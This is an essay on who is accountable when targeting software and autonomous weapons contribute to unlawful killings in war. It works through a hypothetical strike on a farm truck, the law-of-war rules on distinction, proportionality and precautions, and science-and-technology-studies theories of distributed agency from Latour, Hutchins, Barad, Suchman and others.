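# Human accountability for autonomous weapons when people and machines act together

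## What is the problem of accountability for autonomous weapons?

Accountability for autonomous weapons is a problem in the law and ethics of war. When software helps choose a target and the attack kills people whom the law protects, someone should have to explain the decision and face the consequences, but it is often unclear who. Armed forces already use weapons that select and attack certain targets without a person approving each strike, and they increasingly use software that proposes targets for a person to approve. In both cases, people and machines produce the result together, but international humanitarian law, which limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight, places its duties on human beings. Governments are negotiating over the subject, and on 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to open a path towards an international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, as The New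 Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most favoured a legally binding text, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

### A hypothetical strike

Suppose an army is trying to destroy rocket launchers that its enemy hides among farms. Software combines drone video, intercepted phone signals and records of earlier launches, and ranks vehicles by how closely they resemble a launcher. A flatbed truck comes to the top of the list with a score of 87 out of 100. An operator at brigade headquarters has forty seconds to approve or reject a strike. The operator sees long tubes on the truck bed in a still image and approves. A missile destroys the truck. The tubes were irrigation pipes, and the strike kills six members of a farming family.

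Many people contributed to those deaths. The operator approved the target and a missile crew fired. The brigade commander had set the forty-second limit, because launchers move soon after they fire. Intelligence analysts had chosen which phone records to feed into the software. Earlier, a military lawyer had reviewed the system, procurement officials had accepted the supplier's test results, and engineers had decided that any vehicle scoring above 80 should appear on the operator's screen. Contract workers had sorted thousands of training pictures into launchers and other vehicles, and few of the pictures showed farm equipment. Executives sold the system and ministers paid for it. The software, the drone's camera, the layout of the screen and the missile also contributed. A change to almost any of these might have saved the family.

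### Weapons, software and the people who use them

Automation means giving a machine a task that a person would otherwise perform. The army in the example has automated its search for targets but kept a person to approve them, so its software is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, examines such tools in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. The paper describes a move from software that only classifies what a sensor has picked up, such as an armoured vehicle, to software that predicts with 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery against it.

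An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force when the measurements match a general "target profile", such as that of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. This definition does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes landmines as crude autonomous weapons. It excludes a missile that only steers itself towards a target someone has chosen.

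The United States Department of Defense uses almost the same definition, which Bächle and Bareis (2025) quote in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*. They add that the word "autonomous" remains vague because definitions do not specify in what sense or to what degree a system is autonomous, and they regard weapons wholly beyond human control as largely a conceptual possibility. The ICRC reports that autonomous weapons are already in use, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and often under human supervision. Both can be true because a weapon can pick its own target and still depend on people to decide where to put it, when to switch it on and what it may attack.

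The line between the two kinds of system also blurs in practice. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they dive at a target, usually wait for a person's approval, but *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used some that attack without approval in the last stage of flight. Decision-support systems can also come close to autonomy. The ICRC warns that when one program merges several steps of analysis that people used to carry out separately, the person at the end may have nothing left to do but accept or refuse a finished plan.

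Whether that person still decides anything depends on deliberation, which here means weighing reasons for and against an act and requires the time, information and power to decide against it. The operator in the example had the power to reject the truck as a target, but did not deliberate in this sense because they had only forty seconds and one still image. An operator who watched an hour of video but had no authority to stop the strike would not have deliberated either.

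### Responsibility and accountability

Much of the argument about autonomous weapons depends on distinguishing responsibility from accountability, though people often use the words as synonyms. A person is responsible for an outcome if others can rightly praise or blame them for it, or require them to do something about it. This depends on what the person did, knew and could have done. A person is accountable if they must explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Accountability also requires a forum, such as a court, a commander or a parliament, with access to the facts and some power to act on them.

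Responsibility and accountability can each exist without the other. Suppose the brigade commander had read a warning that the software confused farm equipment with launchers, and had kept the forty-second limit anyway. The commander would be responsible for the deaths. But if the army then classified the records and opened no inquiry, nobody would hold the commander accountable.

Suppose instead that the warning never left the supplier's office, and a court martial convicts the operator for approving the strike. The operator has had to explain and has suffered the consequences, so this is accountability of a kind. But the operator could not have known about the fault and had no time to discover it, and so may deserve little or no blame. Bode considers this outcome likely in general, because the person who appears to be in control tends to count as the main moral decision-maker, even if they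 had little influence over the process.

The gap between the two ideas also appears in the official positions. The ICRC states firmly that humans remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine, but in the same paper it sets aside the question of how to hold users of autonomous weapons accountable in practice. The duty it describes could exist even if no tribunal ever managed to enforce it.

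### Three rules of the law of war

Most questions about whether an attack was lawful depend on three rules. They appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also considers them customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty.

Distinction is the rule that forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is also protected. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and warships meet this test by their nature, but other objects may meet it only temporarily. For example, a civilian lorry that soldiers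 borrow to reach the front is a lawful target while it carries them and a civilian object again afterwards. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires forces to presume that a person, or an object that normally serves civilian purposes, is civilian.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a genuine military objective, if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker should have expected when deciding to attack, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a violation, and a reckless attack can still be unlawful if it kills few people only because it missed. There is no formula for this comparison, so someone has to judge how much harm is too much for a given advantage.

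The rule on precautions in attack applies before and during a strike. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and they must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, given both humanitarian and military considerations. The treaty assigns several of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

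In the farm example, the truck was a civilian object, but an honest and careful mistake about a target is different from a decision to attack civilians, so an investigator applying the rules would want to know what the operator believed and why. The investigator would also ask whether a second pass by the drone would have shown the pipes, whether there was time for one, and, if not, whether the time limit was itself a failure of precaution by the commander. The score of 87 doesn't resolve these questions, because it measures resemblance to a set of pictures, while the law requires a judgement about this particular truck at the time of the attack.

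No person chooses the particular target of an autonomous weapon, so someone has to judge earlier whether its strikes will be lawful. The ICRC holds that before activating the weapon, commanders must satisfy themselves that every strike it could carry out will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. It considers this possible only under strict limits on targets, time and place. It finds the task even harder when the targets are people, because a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder a weapon. Some governments read the existing law as less restrictive than the ICRC does, which is one reason the ICRC wants a new treaty.

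### Why researchers study people and machines as one system

Legal accountability starts with identifying the people who made the decisions. Science and technology studies (STS), the field that examines how people make and use science and technology and how these in turn shape social life, often takes the sociotechnical system as its basic unit instead. Such a system consists of people, machines, rules and organisations that function together, and researchers study it as a whole.

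The case for assessing people and machines as a unit is partly practical. Bode sets out an old criticism, from research on system design, of the view often held by military planners that people and machines form a team in which each does what it does best. Giving a task to a machine can remove a human weakness, but it also changes what the remaining people do and creates new weaknesses, such as the difficulty of staying alert while supervising an automatic process. An operator who has approved two hundred correct proposals from a machine will look at the next one differently from a person who has searched for launchers by hand. Neither testing the software alone nor assessing the operator's eyesight and training would reveal that difference.

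It is also hard to say which part of the result belongs to the machine. A computer produced the score of 87, but the score depended on the workers who sorted the pictures and the company that decided which pictures to buy. Bode argues that people make many choices in designing these technologies, so it is doubtful from the start that a machine's agency can be separate from human activity. Agency here means the capacity to act and make a difference to what happens; whether it requires intention is disputed. Many STS scholars hold that agency is distributed, meaning that people and things produce an action together.

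Hospitals face a version of the same problem. In *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner ask whether designers, users and institutions can take responsibility for the outcomes of automated decisions in healthcare. War differs in that killing can be lawful, and its lawfulness depends on the kind of judgements the three rules require.

### Two demands

Weber and Suchman (2016) combine the two ways of thinking in *Human–machine autonomies*. They are STS scholars who oppose the growing automation of weapons, and they treat a machine's autonomy as an effect of its arrangement with people, not as a property inside it. They also begin from the legal premise that killing in war is lawful only if combatants can be told from non-combatants, and they take seriously the requirement that human beings answer for the killing. The opening of their essay, which the blog Geographical Imaginations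 reproduced in *Crossing the line*, ends by calling for attention both to "the inseparability of human-machine agencies" in present-day warfare and to the need to mark out human agency and responsibility within political, legal and moral systems of accountability.

So an adequate account of the strike on the farm would have to describe the killing as something people and machines did together, and also name the people who must answer for it.

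An account that ignores how people and machines acted together will get the causes wrong. An inquiry that stopped at the operator would find a person who mistook pipes for launch tubes in forty seconds. The army could dismiss that person and put another in front of the same screen, with the same time limit and software, and the next farm would be no safer. Weber and Suchman also have a political reason for treating the action as joint. If increasing automation is the product of particular practices and is not inevitable, people can change those practices. Bode (2026) raised the idea at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in June 2026, describing human agency as an under-recognised dimension of human judgement and control.

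The demand for named people has a different source. States and armed groups are abstract entities, as the ICRC points out, and the law of war takes effect only through what human beings decide and do. If the duty to verify targets belonged to "the system", nobody in particular would have to perform it. Courts and other institutions of justice also need human addressees, as Bode accepts, although she treats agency as distributed. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), written from within the defence establishment, reaches a similar view from history. It argues that artillery, strategic bombing and precision missiles each put more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and that artificial intelligence speeds up this trend without fundamentally changing the moral structure that governs it. On that view, a longer chain between commanders and the people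 killed does not excuse the commanders.

The two demands are harder to reconcile when a machine takes part in the act. When three people rob a bank, a court can describe the robbery as a joint act and still convict all three, because each robber can answer for it. In the strike on the farm, part of the failure came from the software, which had learned from its training pictures to associate long tubes with rocket launchers. No engineer wrote that association into the program and no officer approved it. An investigator can trace it back to the people who chose the pictures, who had never heard of the farm and were doing an ordinary job with ordinary care. Or the investigator can attribute it to the software, which cannot explain itself to a court or suffer a penalty. Philosophers call the second result a responsibility gap, and Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, connects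 the worry about such gaps with the habit of crediting machines with independent agency.

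## How can agency belong to people and machines together?

People who worry about responsibility gaps assume that an investigator can separate the software's part in a killing from the people's parts. Scholars who hold that agency is distributed doubt this. They see dividing an act among its participants as a further step that someone has to take and defend. They developed their views from cases as different as a shooting, a speed bump, the bridge of a navy ship and an office photocopier, and they disagree about whether people and things contribute to an act in the same way. The law of war gives duties only to people, so it has to treat their contributions as different from those of things.

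### A citizen with a gun

Actor-network theory is an approach to social research that explains an event by tracing the connections among everyone and everything that made a difference to it. Callon set out several of its principles in *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986), a study of why scallops were disappearing from St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. One principle was to begin without distinguishing the natural from the social. The theory's leading figure, the French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour, uses a killing to illustrate it in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999).

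Latour starts from two slogans in the American argument over gun control. Campaigners for restrictions say that guns kill people. The National Rifle Association (NRA) answers that people kill people and guns do not. Latour calls the first slogan materialist because it holds that the gun itself turns an innocent citizen into a criminal. In the second, the gun is a neutral tool that a good person will use well and a crook badly, and it only makes killing quicker and less messy than it would be with a knife or fists.

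Latour admits that he has caricatured both sides, and he thinks neither can hold its position in a pure form. Nobody really believes that guns kill by themselves. The materialist means that someone who would otherwise only have been angry may kill if a gun is within reach, so what people are depends partly on what they are holding. The NRA must concede that the gun does something, but it denies that the gun can change a person's moral character, which it considers good or bad from birth.

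In Latour's version, an angry person wants revenge but is not strong enough to take it, so they make a detour and pick up a gun. Latour asks which goal the combination of person and gun will pursue. If it returns to the person's original goal, the gun was only a tool and the NRA is right. If it shifts to whatever the gun is for, the materialists are right. He thinks a third outcome is more common, in which a new goal appears that neither had before, as when someone who wanted only to hurt an enemy now wants to kill.

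Latour calls this shift translation, meaning the creation of a new link that changes both of the things it joins. The actor in the shooting is then "a citizen-gun, a gun-citizen". The citizen is a different person with the gun in hand, and the gun is a different object from the one that lay in the armoury, because a sporting gun has become a weapon.

Latour uses the word actant for anything, human or not, that plays a part in an action, so that he can discuss such combinations without reserving action for people. An actant need not be a single person or object. He points out that he could also describe the gunman as a class of unemployed loiterers or a set of unconscious motives, and the gun as a product that a lobby puts into the hands of children or a spring that drives a pin into a cartridge. He concludes that neither people nor guns kill, and that the various actants must share responsibility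 for the action.

Latour made this story up, so it cannot show how often a gun changes what its holder wants. He also credits every actant with goals, "or functions, as engineers prefer to say", but the two differ. A function is what somebody made a thing to do, or what it regularly does, while a goal is something its holder can weigh, regret or give up. Only the citizen in the story comes to want a death, even if the wish would never have arisen without the gun, and only the citizen could reconsider and put the gun down. The story therefore makes a good case that things can alter human intentions, which is more than the NRA allows, but it does not show that the gun intends anything.

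### Speed bumps and door-closers

The citizen is present when the gun goes off, but many of the people who shaped the outcome of the strike on the farm were far away and had finished their work months earlier. Latour's idea of delegation applies to cases like this.

A university wants drivers to slow down on its campus. A sign would appeal to their conscience by warning that they may hurt a student. A speed bump gives them a different reason to slow down, to avoid damaging their suspension. Latour remarks that far more people respond to the second reason, at least in France, and that the chancellor does not care which one worked. The engineers have delegated the enforcement of the speed limit to concrete. The bump, whose French name means "sleeping policeman", enforces the limit day and night without an engineer or police officer present. For Latour, the wills of engineers, chancellors and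 lawmakers are therefore mixed into the bump along with the gravel and paint, and what these absent people did long ago still acts on the driver today.

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour works out what a thing does by imagining what other people or things would have to do if it were not there. Without hinges, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again. An automatic door-closer does a porter's work, but it also changes how people must behave. If its spring is too strong, the door slams, and people have to pass through quickly and well apart. People who work in the building learn to do this, but visitors who don't know about the door get bloody noses. Latour calls the behaviour a device imposes on people "prescription", a word he borrows from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich, and he calls the role an artefact lays out for its users its "script".

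People can rewrite a device's script if they have access to the device. Latour describes a car that flashed a light and sounded an alarm until he fastened his seat belt. One morning he decided to break the law, endured the noise for twenty seconds and gave in. Later he told his garage to disconnect the switch.

The same rule shows what the software did in the strike on the farm. Without it, analysts would have had to watch the video and decide which vehicles to examine more closely. The engineers who set the threshold at 80 had in effect made that decision in advance. The screen also had a script. It gave the operator two options and forty seconds, with no way to answer that the picture was unclear and the drone should pass again.

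However, designers do not fully control what they delegate. In *Morality and Technology* (2002), Latour observes that nobody knows exactly what speed bumps will do, which is why disputes over them so often end in France's highest administrative court or in hospital. He argues that anyone who changes the means also changes the end, usually without noticing. A delegated act is therefore harder to trace than the picture of a hidden policeman suggests, because it comes partly from what the designers wanted and partly from encounters they did not foresee.

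Latour extends the argument from single devices to whole organisations. He writes in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* that flying belongs to an association that includes airports, launch pads and ticket counters as well as aircraft, and so "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies." The members of such an association are usually hard to see. Nobody at a lecture thinks about the overhead projector until it breaks down and repairers reveal a lens, a bulb and many other parts, each with a history and people who look after it. Latour calls the projector's condition before the breakdown blackboxing, because the audience knows only what goes in and what comes out. His gravest example of such a failure is the loss of a space shuttle, after which investigators recovered tens of thousands of pages of drafts and orders from NASA. By this account, the number of participants in an action depends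 partly on how hard anyone has looked for them, and people tend to look hard only after a failure.

### Finding a ship's position

The American anthropologist and cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins made a similar argument about thinking. For his book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he observed navigation aboard a US Navy helicopter carrier. Near land, the crew had to fix the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the bridge, took the bearings of landmarks through telescopic sights and telephoned them to a third, who wrote them in a log. A fourth drew each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship lay where the lines crossed. Three lines seldom met at exactly one point, so the crew used the size of the small triangle between them to judge how far to trust the result.

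Nobody on the bridge worked out the position alone. The sailors at the sights did not need to know where the ship was, and the sailor at the chart did not need to see the landmarks. Hutchins describes the procedure as one computation, in which the crew read a number from the sight, say it aloud, write it in the log and draw it as a pencil line. He concludes that a team with its instruments has cognitive abilities that none of its members has, so testing each sailor separately would not show how the ship finds its way.

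The crew could also reorganise its work without a plan. Once, the ship lost steam power as it came into harbour, and then its main compass failed. The crew now had to make several corrections to each bearing by hand, which was more arithmetic than its usual division of labour could handle. Over the next few dozen bearings, sailors passed small parts of the work to one another until the team settled into an efficient new procedure.

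Hutchins's claim is narrower than Latour's. He spreads the processing of information over people and instruments without crediting the instruments with goals. A pencil line on a chart can store a bearing without wanting anything. His case also shows that joint performance is compatible with personal answerability in one organisation, since the US Navy holds a captain answerable for a ship's safe navigation even though the captain does not personally calculate its position. But the navigation team had advantages that the brigade headquarters in the farm example lacked. Its members shared a goal, they could talk to one another, and the next fix, a few minutes later, would usually expose an error in the last one.

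### Where the person ends and the instrument begins

Hutchins treats sailors and instruments as existing before they work together, whereas the feminist philosopher and physicist Karen Barad argues that things become distinct only through their relation. Barad calls this *intra-action*, a word coined to replace *interaction*, which suggests that two separate things meet and then affect each other.

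The idea comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. Suchman explains in *Agencies in Technology Design* that Barad follows Bohr in treating an observed object and the "agencies of observation" as a single whole. A particular apparatus divides this whole into something that observes and something observed, and a different apparatus would divide it elsewhere. Barad calls this division an agential cut. The relation comes before the separate parts, which exist only through the cut.

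One of Bohr's illustrations is a person feeling their way through a dark room with a stick. If they grip it firmly, they stop noticing the stick and feel the furniture at its far end, so the stick is part of the person exploring. If they hold it loosely, the stick becomes an object that the hand can feel. The same stick can therefore play either role, depending on how the person holds it.

An army makes cuts of this kind too. While the operator examines the truck, the operator, the screen and the drone are on the observing side, and the truck is the object. If the brigade measures how quickly its operators deal with the list, the operators become the object. An inquiry may later draw the line between an operator who decided and software that was only equipment. On Barad's view, none of these cuts existed beforehand, but they are not arbitrary, because the material world can "kick back", in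 Barad's phrase.

Barad concludes that whoever takes part in drawing boundaries must account for them, because boundaries have consequences and could be drawn elsewhere. A court would not recognise this demanding idea of accountability. As Suchman reads it, the task is to understand what an arrangement does and judge how it distributes benefits and harms, rather than to identify an author in any simple sense. This would give an investigator a reason to ask why the report names the operator and not the supplier, but no rule for deciding whom it should name.

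### Suchman's asymmetry

Lucy Suchman came to this subject in the 1980s at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where she filmed pairs of people trying to use a photocopier with an experimental help system. The users could see and hear each other, and each could tell when the other was confused. The copier could detect only a few events, such as someone pressing a button or lifting a cover. If the users made a mistake the sensors missed, the next instruction appeared as usual, and they assumed they had done the right thing. In the study, which Suchman described in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), people and a machine jointly produced a result, good or bad, with very unequal access to what was going on.

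Her later work keeps both halves of that observation. In *Agencies in Technology Design* she says that the idea that humans and artefacts constitute each other has usefully corrected the picture of self-contained people facing self-contained machines. But she thinks the idea now needs a closer look, because it passes over the different ways they constitute each other and the differences of position within an arrangement. She prefers to speak of configurations and of reconfiguring them. A configuration is a particular arrangement of people and technologies that makes some actions possible and others not.

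One study she draws on is Dawn Goodwin's observation of anaesthetists at work. Goodwin describes how a patient's capacity to stay alive during surgery passes gradually from the patient's body to a configuration of staff, machines and routines, and then back. The unconscious patient still communicates in a sense, through signs that the anaesthetist has to read. The capacity to breathe here belongs to the configuration, but its members have unequal parts in it. The ventilator moves air, while the anaesthetist interprets what is happening, worries about it and gives an account of it.

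Suchman also asks who disappears from view when people describe a machine as acting by itself. She cites Margun Aanestad's research on keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works from a camera image instead of looking directly into the body. This made the nurses who set up and adjusted the equipment more important to the operation, but standard pictures of the operating theatre still left them at the margin. The people who sorted the training pictures in the farm example are in a similar position, because the operator's screen showed no trace of their work.

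In *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Suchman argues that people and artefacts constitute each other, but not in the same way. It is people who assemble and reassemble these arrangements, though the arrangements also shape them. She differs from Latour on this point. He proposes to hold constant the list of competences that people and things can exchange, and he treats fully formed subjects and objects as a possible end point of the analysis, never its beginning. Suchman accepts that nature did not permanently fix the line between humans and machines, but she insists that analysts should recover the differences that a given arrangement produces, including who configured it and who bears its burdens.

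Software that learns from examples somewhat challenges Suchman's position, because it too arranges what people can see and do. The program in the farm example determined, in a loose sense, which vehicles the operator saw. Suchman can reply that people chose to give the ranking that role and could take it away, and that an operator with enough time could have asked what farmers in the district put on their trucks. The program had no way to raise that question. This difference between operator and program comes from their access and position, and does not depend on the idea that each person carries agency inside them. It is also compatible with the idea that a machine's autonomy depends on its configuration.

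### Causing and intending

The dispute over Latour's symmetry began when the sociologists Collins and Yearley (1992), in *Epistemological chicken*, attacked Callon's study of scallops and Latour's study of door-closers. In their reply, *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Latour and Callon (1992) describe the charge as bringing back naturalism and technical determinism, the view that technology dictates how people live.

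*The Mangle of Practice* (Pickering, 1993) presents the objection as a dilemma for any sociologist who wants to say that material things act. The sociologist can treat statements about what a thing does as the work of the scientists who made them, but then only people appear in the explanation. Or the sociologist can take the thing's behaviour at face value, but then has to defer to the scientists, who have the instruments and concepts to say what it is. This argument is about who has the authority to describe things, and does not yet address intentions. It matters for weapons because an inquiry into what the software contributed to a strike may have to ask the company that sold it.

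Pickering thinks the dilemma is avoidable because, when people are developing something new, even the experts do not know what it will do. His example is Donald Glaser, an American physicist who wanted to study rare particles in the early 1950s. Glaser needed a detector denser than the existing cloud chambers, which were filled with vapour. After several failures, he built one filled with superheated liquid, in which bubbles formed along a particle's path. He hoped to use this bubble chamber on cosmic rays and avoid what he called the "factory environment" of the big accelerators. But cosmic rays arrive at random, and the chamber could not expand fast enough after a signal to catch a track before it faded. He tried several triggers, including the plink of the liquid as it began to boil, but none worked, so he took his chamber to the accelerators.

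The apparatus made a difference that Glaser neither wanted nor foresaw, and his goals changed as a result. Pickering calls this process a mangle, after the old machine for squeezing water out of washing. He concludes that human and material agency shape each other over time, but he does not treat them as equivalent. He identifies intentionality as the point on which many people disagree with actor-network theory. People imagine situations that do not yet exist and then try to bring them about, and Pickering sees no reason to think that televisions or strands of DNA do this.

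Things without intentions may still have agency. Pickering quotes the philosopher William Whewell, who wrote in 1841 that the same work may be done by various agencies, "by men, by horses, by water, by wind, by steam". Vandenberghe (2025), in *Animism and Reification in Contemporary Theory*, defends a new humanism but still argues for recognising the agency, and even the personhood, of nonhuman beings. Whether to call a river an agent is partly a choice of words, but either way, bringing something about differs from meaning to bring it about.

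That difference is easy to see on the farm. If the truck had carried hay, no missile would have hit it, so the irrigation pipes were among the causes of six deaths. Yet nobody would say that the pipes took part in the killing as the operator did. Anything without which an event would not have happened can count as one of its causes, but to intend a death, someone has to have the death in view and act to bring it about. Applying the law of war constantly requires this distinction, because it involves judging what an attacker aimed at and should have expected, and a pipe cannot aim at or expect anything.

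The British social theorist Dave Elder-Vass (2008) gives the objection a more general basis in *Searching for realism, structure, and agency in Actor Network Theory*. He writes as a critical realist, holding that things have causal powers because of how they are made up, whether or not anyone is observing them. A whole can have powers that its parts lack. Realists therefore think human beings have a characteristic range of powers that other objects do not share, and they object when actor-network theorists treat humans and objects as causally equivalent. Elder-Vass does not want to go back to a sociology without objects, and he calls symmetry a valuable provocation to colleagues who ignore objects altogether. A realist can accept that the gun, the screen and the operator all made a difference, and then ask what kind of thing each one is.

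In a second paper, *Disassembling actor-network theory*, Elder-Vass (2015) finds a deeper problem with Latour's theory. He examines Latour's statement that ferments did not exist before Louis Pasteur studied them in the 1850s. He thinks the statement is consistent because Latour's assemblages, which are temporary gatherings of influences, contain both a thing and what people say about it. On this reading, Pasteur's ferment was the grey stuff in the flask together with his account of it, and that combination was new. Elder-Vass objects that the grey stuff was there all along, and that Latour's theory leaves no way to refer to it separately. Latour later said that the claim would be "completely ridiculous" if taken as metaphysics.

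The principle of distinction depends on keeping the truck separate from its description on the operator's screen. An investigator who treated them as the same thing could not separate the question of whether the truck was a military objective from the question of what the operator had reason to believe about it.

### Symmetry as a method

Defenders of actor-network theory say critics have mistaken a method for a doctrine. Callon's principle of generalised symmetry commits researchers to explaining conflicting viewpoints in the same terms. It is a rule for writing, and it need not imply that a scallop and a fisherman are the same sort of being. In The Society Pages' summary, Edwin Sayes defends the theory by separating agency from intentionality, subjectivity and free will. This leaves a "minimal conception of agency", which covers anything that makes a difference to something else. Latour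 also says in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* that he does not want to extend subjectivity to things or treat humans like objects. He wants to avoid the distinction between subject and object while he describes how people and things combine.

This is a useful way to investigate. An air accident investigator can list both a cracked bolt and a tired pilot as causes without holding the bolt morally responsible. An investigator who assumed that only people act might leave the bolt off the list. In the farm case, the method would list the time limit and the training pictures before anyone settled on the operator as the cause.

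The reply does not cover everything Latour says, though. The chapter with the gun example also asserts that purposeful action and intentionality are properties of institutions and apparatuses, not of objects or humans. This is a claim about the world, as is his conclusion that the actants share responsibility. The claim about intentionality has some truth in it. Latour notes that a gunner whom everyone had abandoned would still be human but would no longer be a soldier, and a plan to destroy rocket launchers makes sense only inside an army. But although people need institutions and tools to form certain intentions, those intentions can still be their own.

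In *Morality and Technology*, Latour reports that colleagues have criticized him for confusing the moral reasoning that people owe one another with the functional relations among objects. He replies that humanity and its tools have developed together for about two and a half million years, and that a being cut off from all technology would be neither human nor moral. His reply again shows that people depend on tools, but it gives no reason to think that tools have acquired a share of the moral reasoning they make possible.

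The method is also hard to follow consistently. Pickering notes that Latour's account of how scientists win allies by translating other people's interests fits only intentional human agents acting on one another. He adds that only people read scientific texts, even if instruments may help to write them.

Even a researcher who followed the method perfectly would have to choose how to describe the weapon, and the method does not settle that choice. A gun can be a spring and a pin, a commercial product or the instrument of a lobby, and Latour moves freely among these descriptions. In an inquiry, the investigator would call engineers if the weapon is a mechanism, executives if it is a product, and ministers if it is an instrument of policy. Minimal agency gives no reason to prefer one description to another, because everything they include made a difference. Barad and Suchman at least recognise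 that someone has to draw a line and answer for where it falls, but they do not say where it should fall after a killing. An investigator using a vocabulary that leaves out intention also cannot distinguish the operator who mistook pipes for launch tubes from one who saw the pipes and approved the strike anyway, because both strikes would involve the same truck, screen, software and missile, and kill the same six people.

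## What does it mean to say that a machine's autonomy is contingent?

To call a machine's autonomy contingent is to say that it results from how people and technologies are configured, and that people could have configured them differently. On this view, autonomy is not a property of the machine itself. The word "autonomous" still suggests such a property, even though engineers and officers who use it rarely mean that the machine has intentions.

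In 2013, according to a New York Times report reproduced by Geographical Imaginations, a B-1 bomber launched an experimental anti-ship missile off southern California. The crew directed the missile at first, but halfway to its destination it cut communication with them. Its software then chose one of three ships, and the missile hit an unmanned 260-foot freighter. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and early critic of such weapons, called this artificial intelligence outside human control. The Pentagon called the missile only semi-autonomous, because it thought people had played a large enough part in the targeting. Gubrud was referring to the minutes after the missile cut communication, while the Pentagon also counted what people had decided before the launch.

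### From self-rule to military roadmaps

The word autonomy comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and the Greeks used it for cities that governed themselves. In the 1780s the philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the word its modern moral sense. For Kant, autonomous people act on a law they give themselves through reason, and not only on their desires or other people's orders. This ties autonomy to responsibility, because if someone could have reflected and refused, we can fairly ask why they did not.

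Weber and Suchman trace how this Enlightenment picture of a self-contained, reasoning individual carried over into artificial intelligence. They concentrate on two movements that seemed to break with it, the first of which was cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on a device to aim anti-aircraft guns by predicting where a plane would be when the shell arrived. He came to describe pilots, gunners and guns alike as systems that steer by feedback, comparing a result with a goal and correcting the difference. A thermostat does this when it switches the heating on and off. Purposeful behaviour no longer seemed to require a reasoning mind, although a person still had to choose the thermostat's target temperature.

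The second movement was behaviour-based robotics. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built robots from layers of simple responses, such as backing away from an obstacle, instead of using the usual method of having a robot plan each move from a detailed internal map. Some of these robots walked over rough ground with no central plan. Their seemingly intelligent behaviour came from contact with their surroundings.

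Weber and Suchman argue that both movements challenged the Enlightenment idea of the individual but then brought parts of it back when designing supposedly autonomous machines. A walking robot's behaviour, for example, depends on the floor, the battery and the researchers who tuned its responses, yet a demonstration presents it as an individual making its own way across a room.

The word "autonomy" has also changed meaning. *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* contrasts a technical sense, in which a robot is autonomous if it performs tasks independently, with the philosophers' sense, which concerns the capacity to choose one's own goals. The anti-ship missile was autonomous in the technical sense for part of its flight, but it could not choose whether to attack ships.

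The US Department of Defense's Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmaps, which plan about 25 years ahead, mix the two senses. Bode and Huelss describe the edition for 2013 to 2038 as a concrete plan for weapons with ever more autonomy in the air, on land and at sea. Weber and Suchman, who examine the same edition closely, open their chapter with a sentence from a roadmap that describes automation as advancing towards systems "able to make decisions and react without human interaction". The previous edition had separated automatic systems, which follow a program, from autonomous ones, which direct themselves towards a goal under "laws and strategies". Suchman (2016) highlights that phrase in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for United Nations weapons talks in Geneva, because it credits machines with something like self-rule.

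Such sentences hardly mention people, so automation seems to advance by itself. A slide in the roboticist Ronald Arkin's 2014 presentation to the US defence industry association NDIA is headed "Lethal Autonomy is Inevitable" and lists the increasing tempo of warfare as a reason. Suchman replies that the demand for speed is partly a product of automation. Armies automate to react faster and to cope with the weaknesses of complex networks, but further automation increases both the pressure for speed and those weaknesses.

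Still, people cannot always easily change what they have made. An arms race consists of human decisions, but a government that holds back alone may lose a war. Weber and Suchman give good reason to think that automation could have taken another course, but much less reason to think that any one army could change it now. Arkin himself named an international treaty, on one of his slides, as the only possible prevention.

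### Autonomy as an effect

Weber and Suchman propose that agency and autonomy are effects of what people say and do and of the materials they use. They draw on feminist work in science and technology studies, including Barad's. For example, calling a missile semi-autonomous may determine which rules apply to it. The material side includes radio links, sensors, fuel, maps and time limits.

In the strike on the farm, the brigade's software was a decision-support system because an operator had to approve each target. If the commander had connected the list directly to the missile launcher, so that any vehicle scoring above 80 drew fire, the same software would have become part of an autonomous weapon without any improvement in its ability to recognise vehicles. An engineer who studied only the recognition program therefore could not tell whether the weapon was autonomous.

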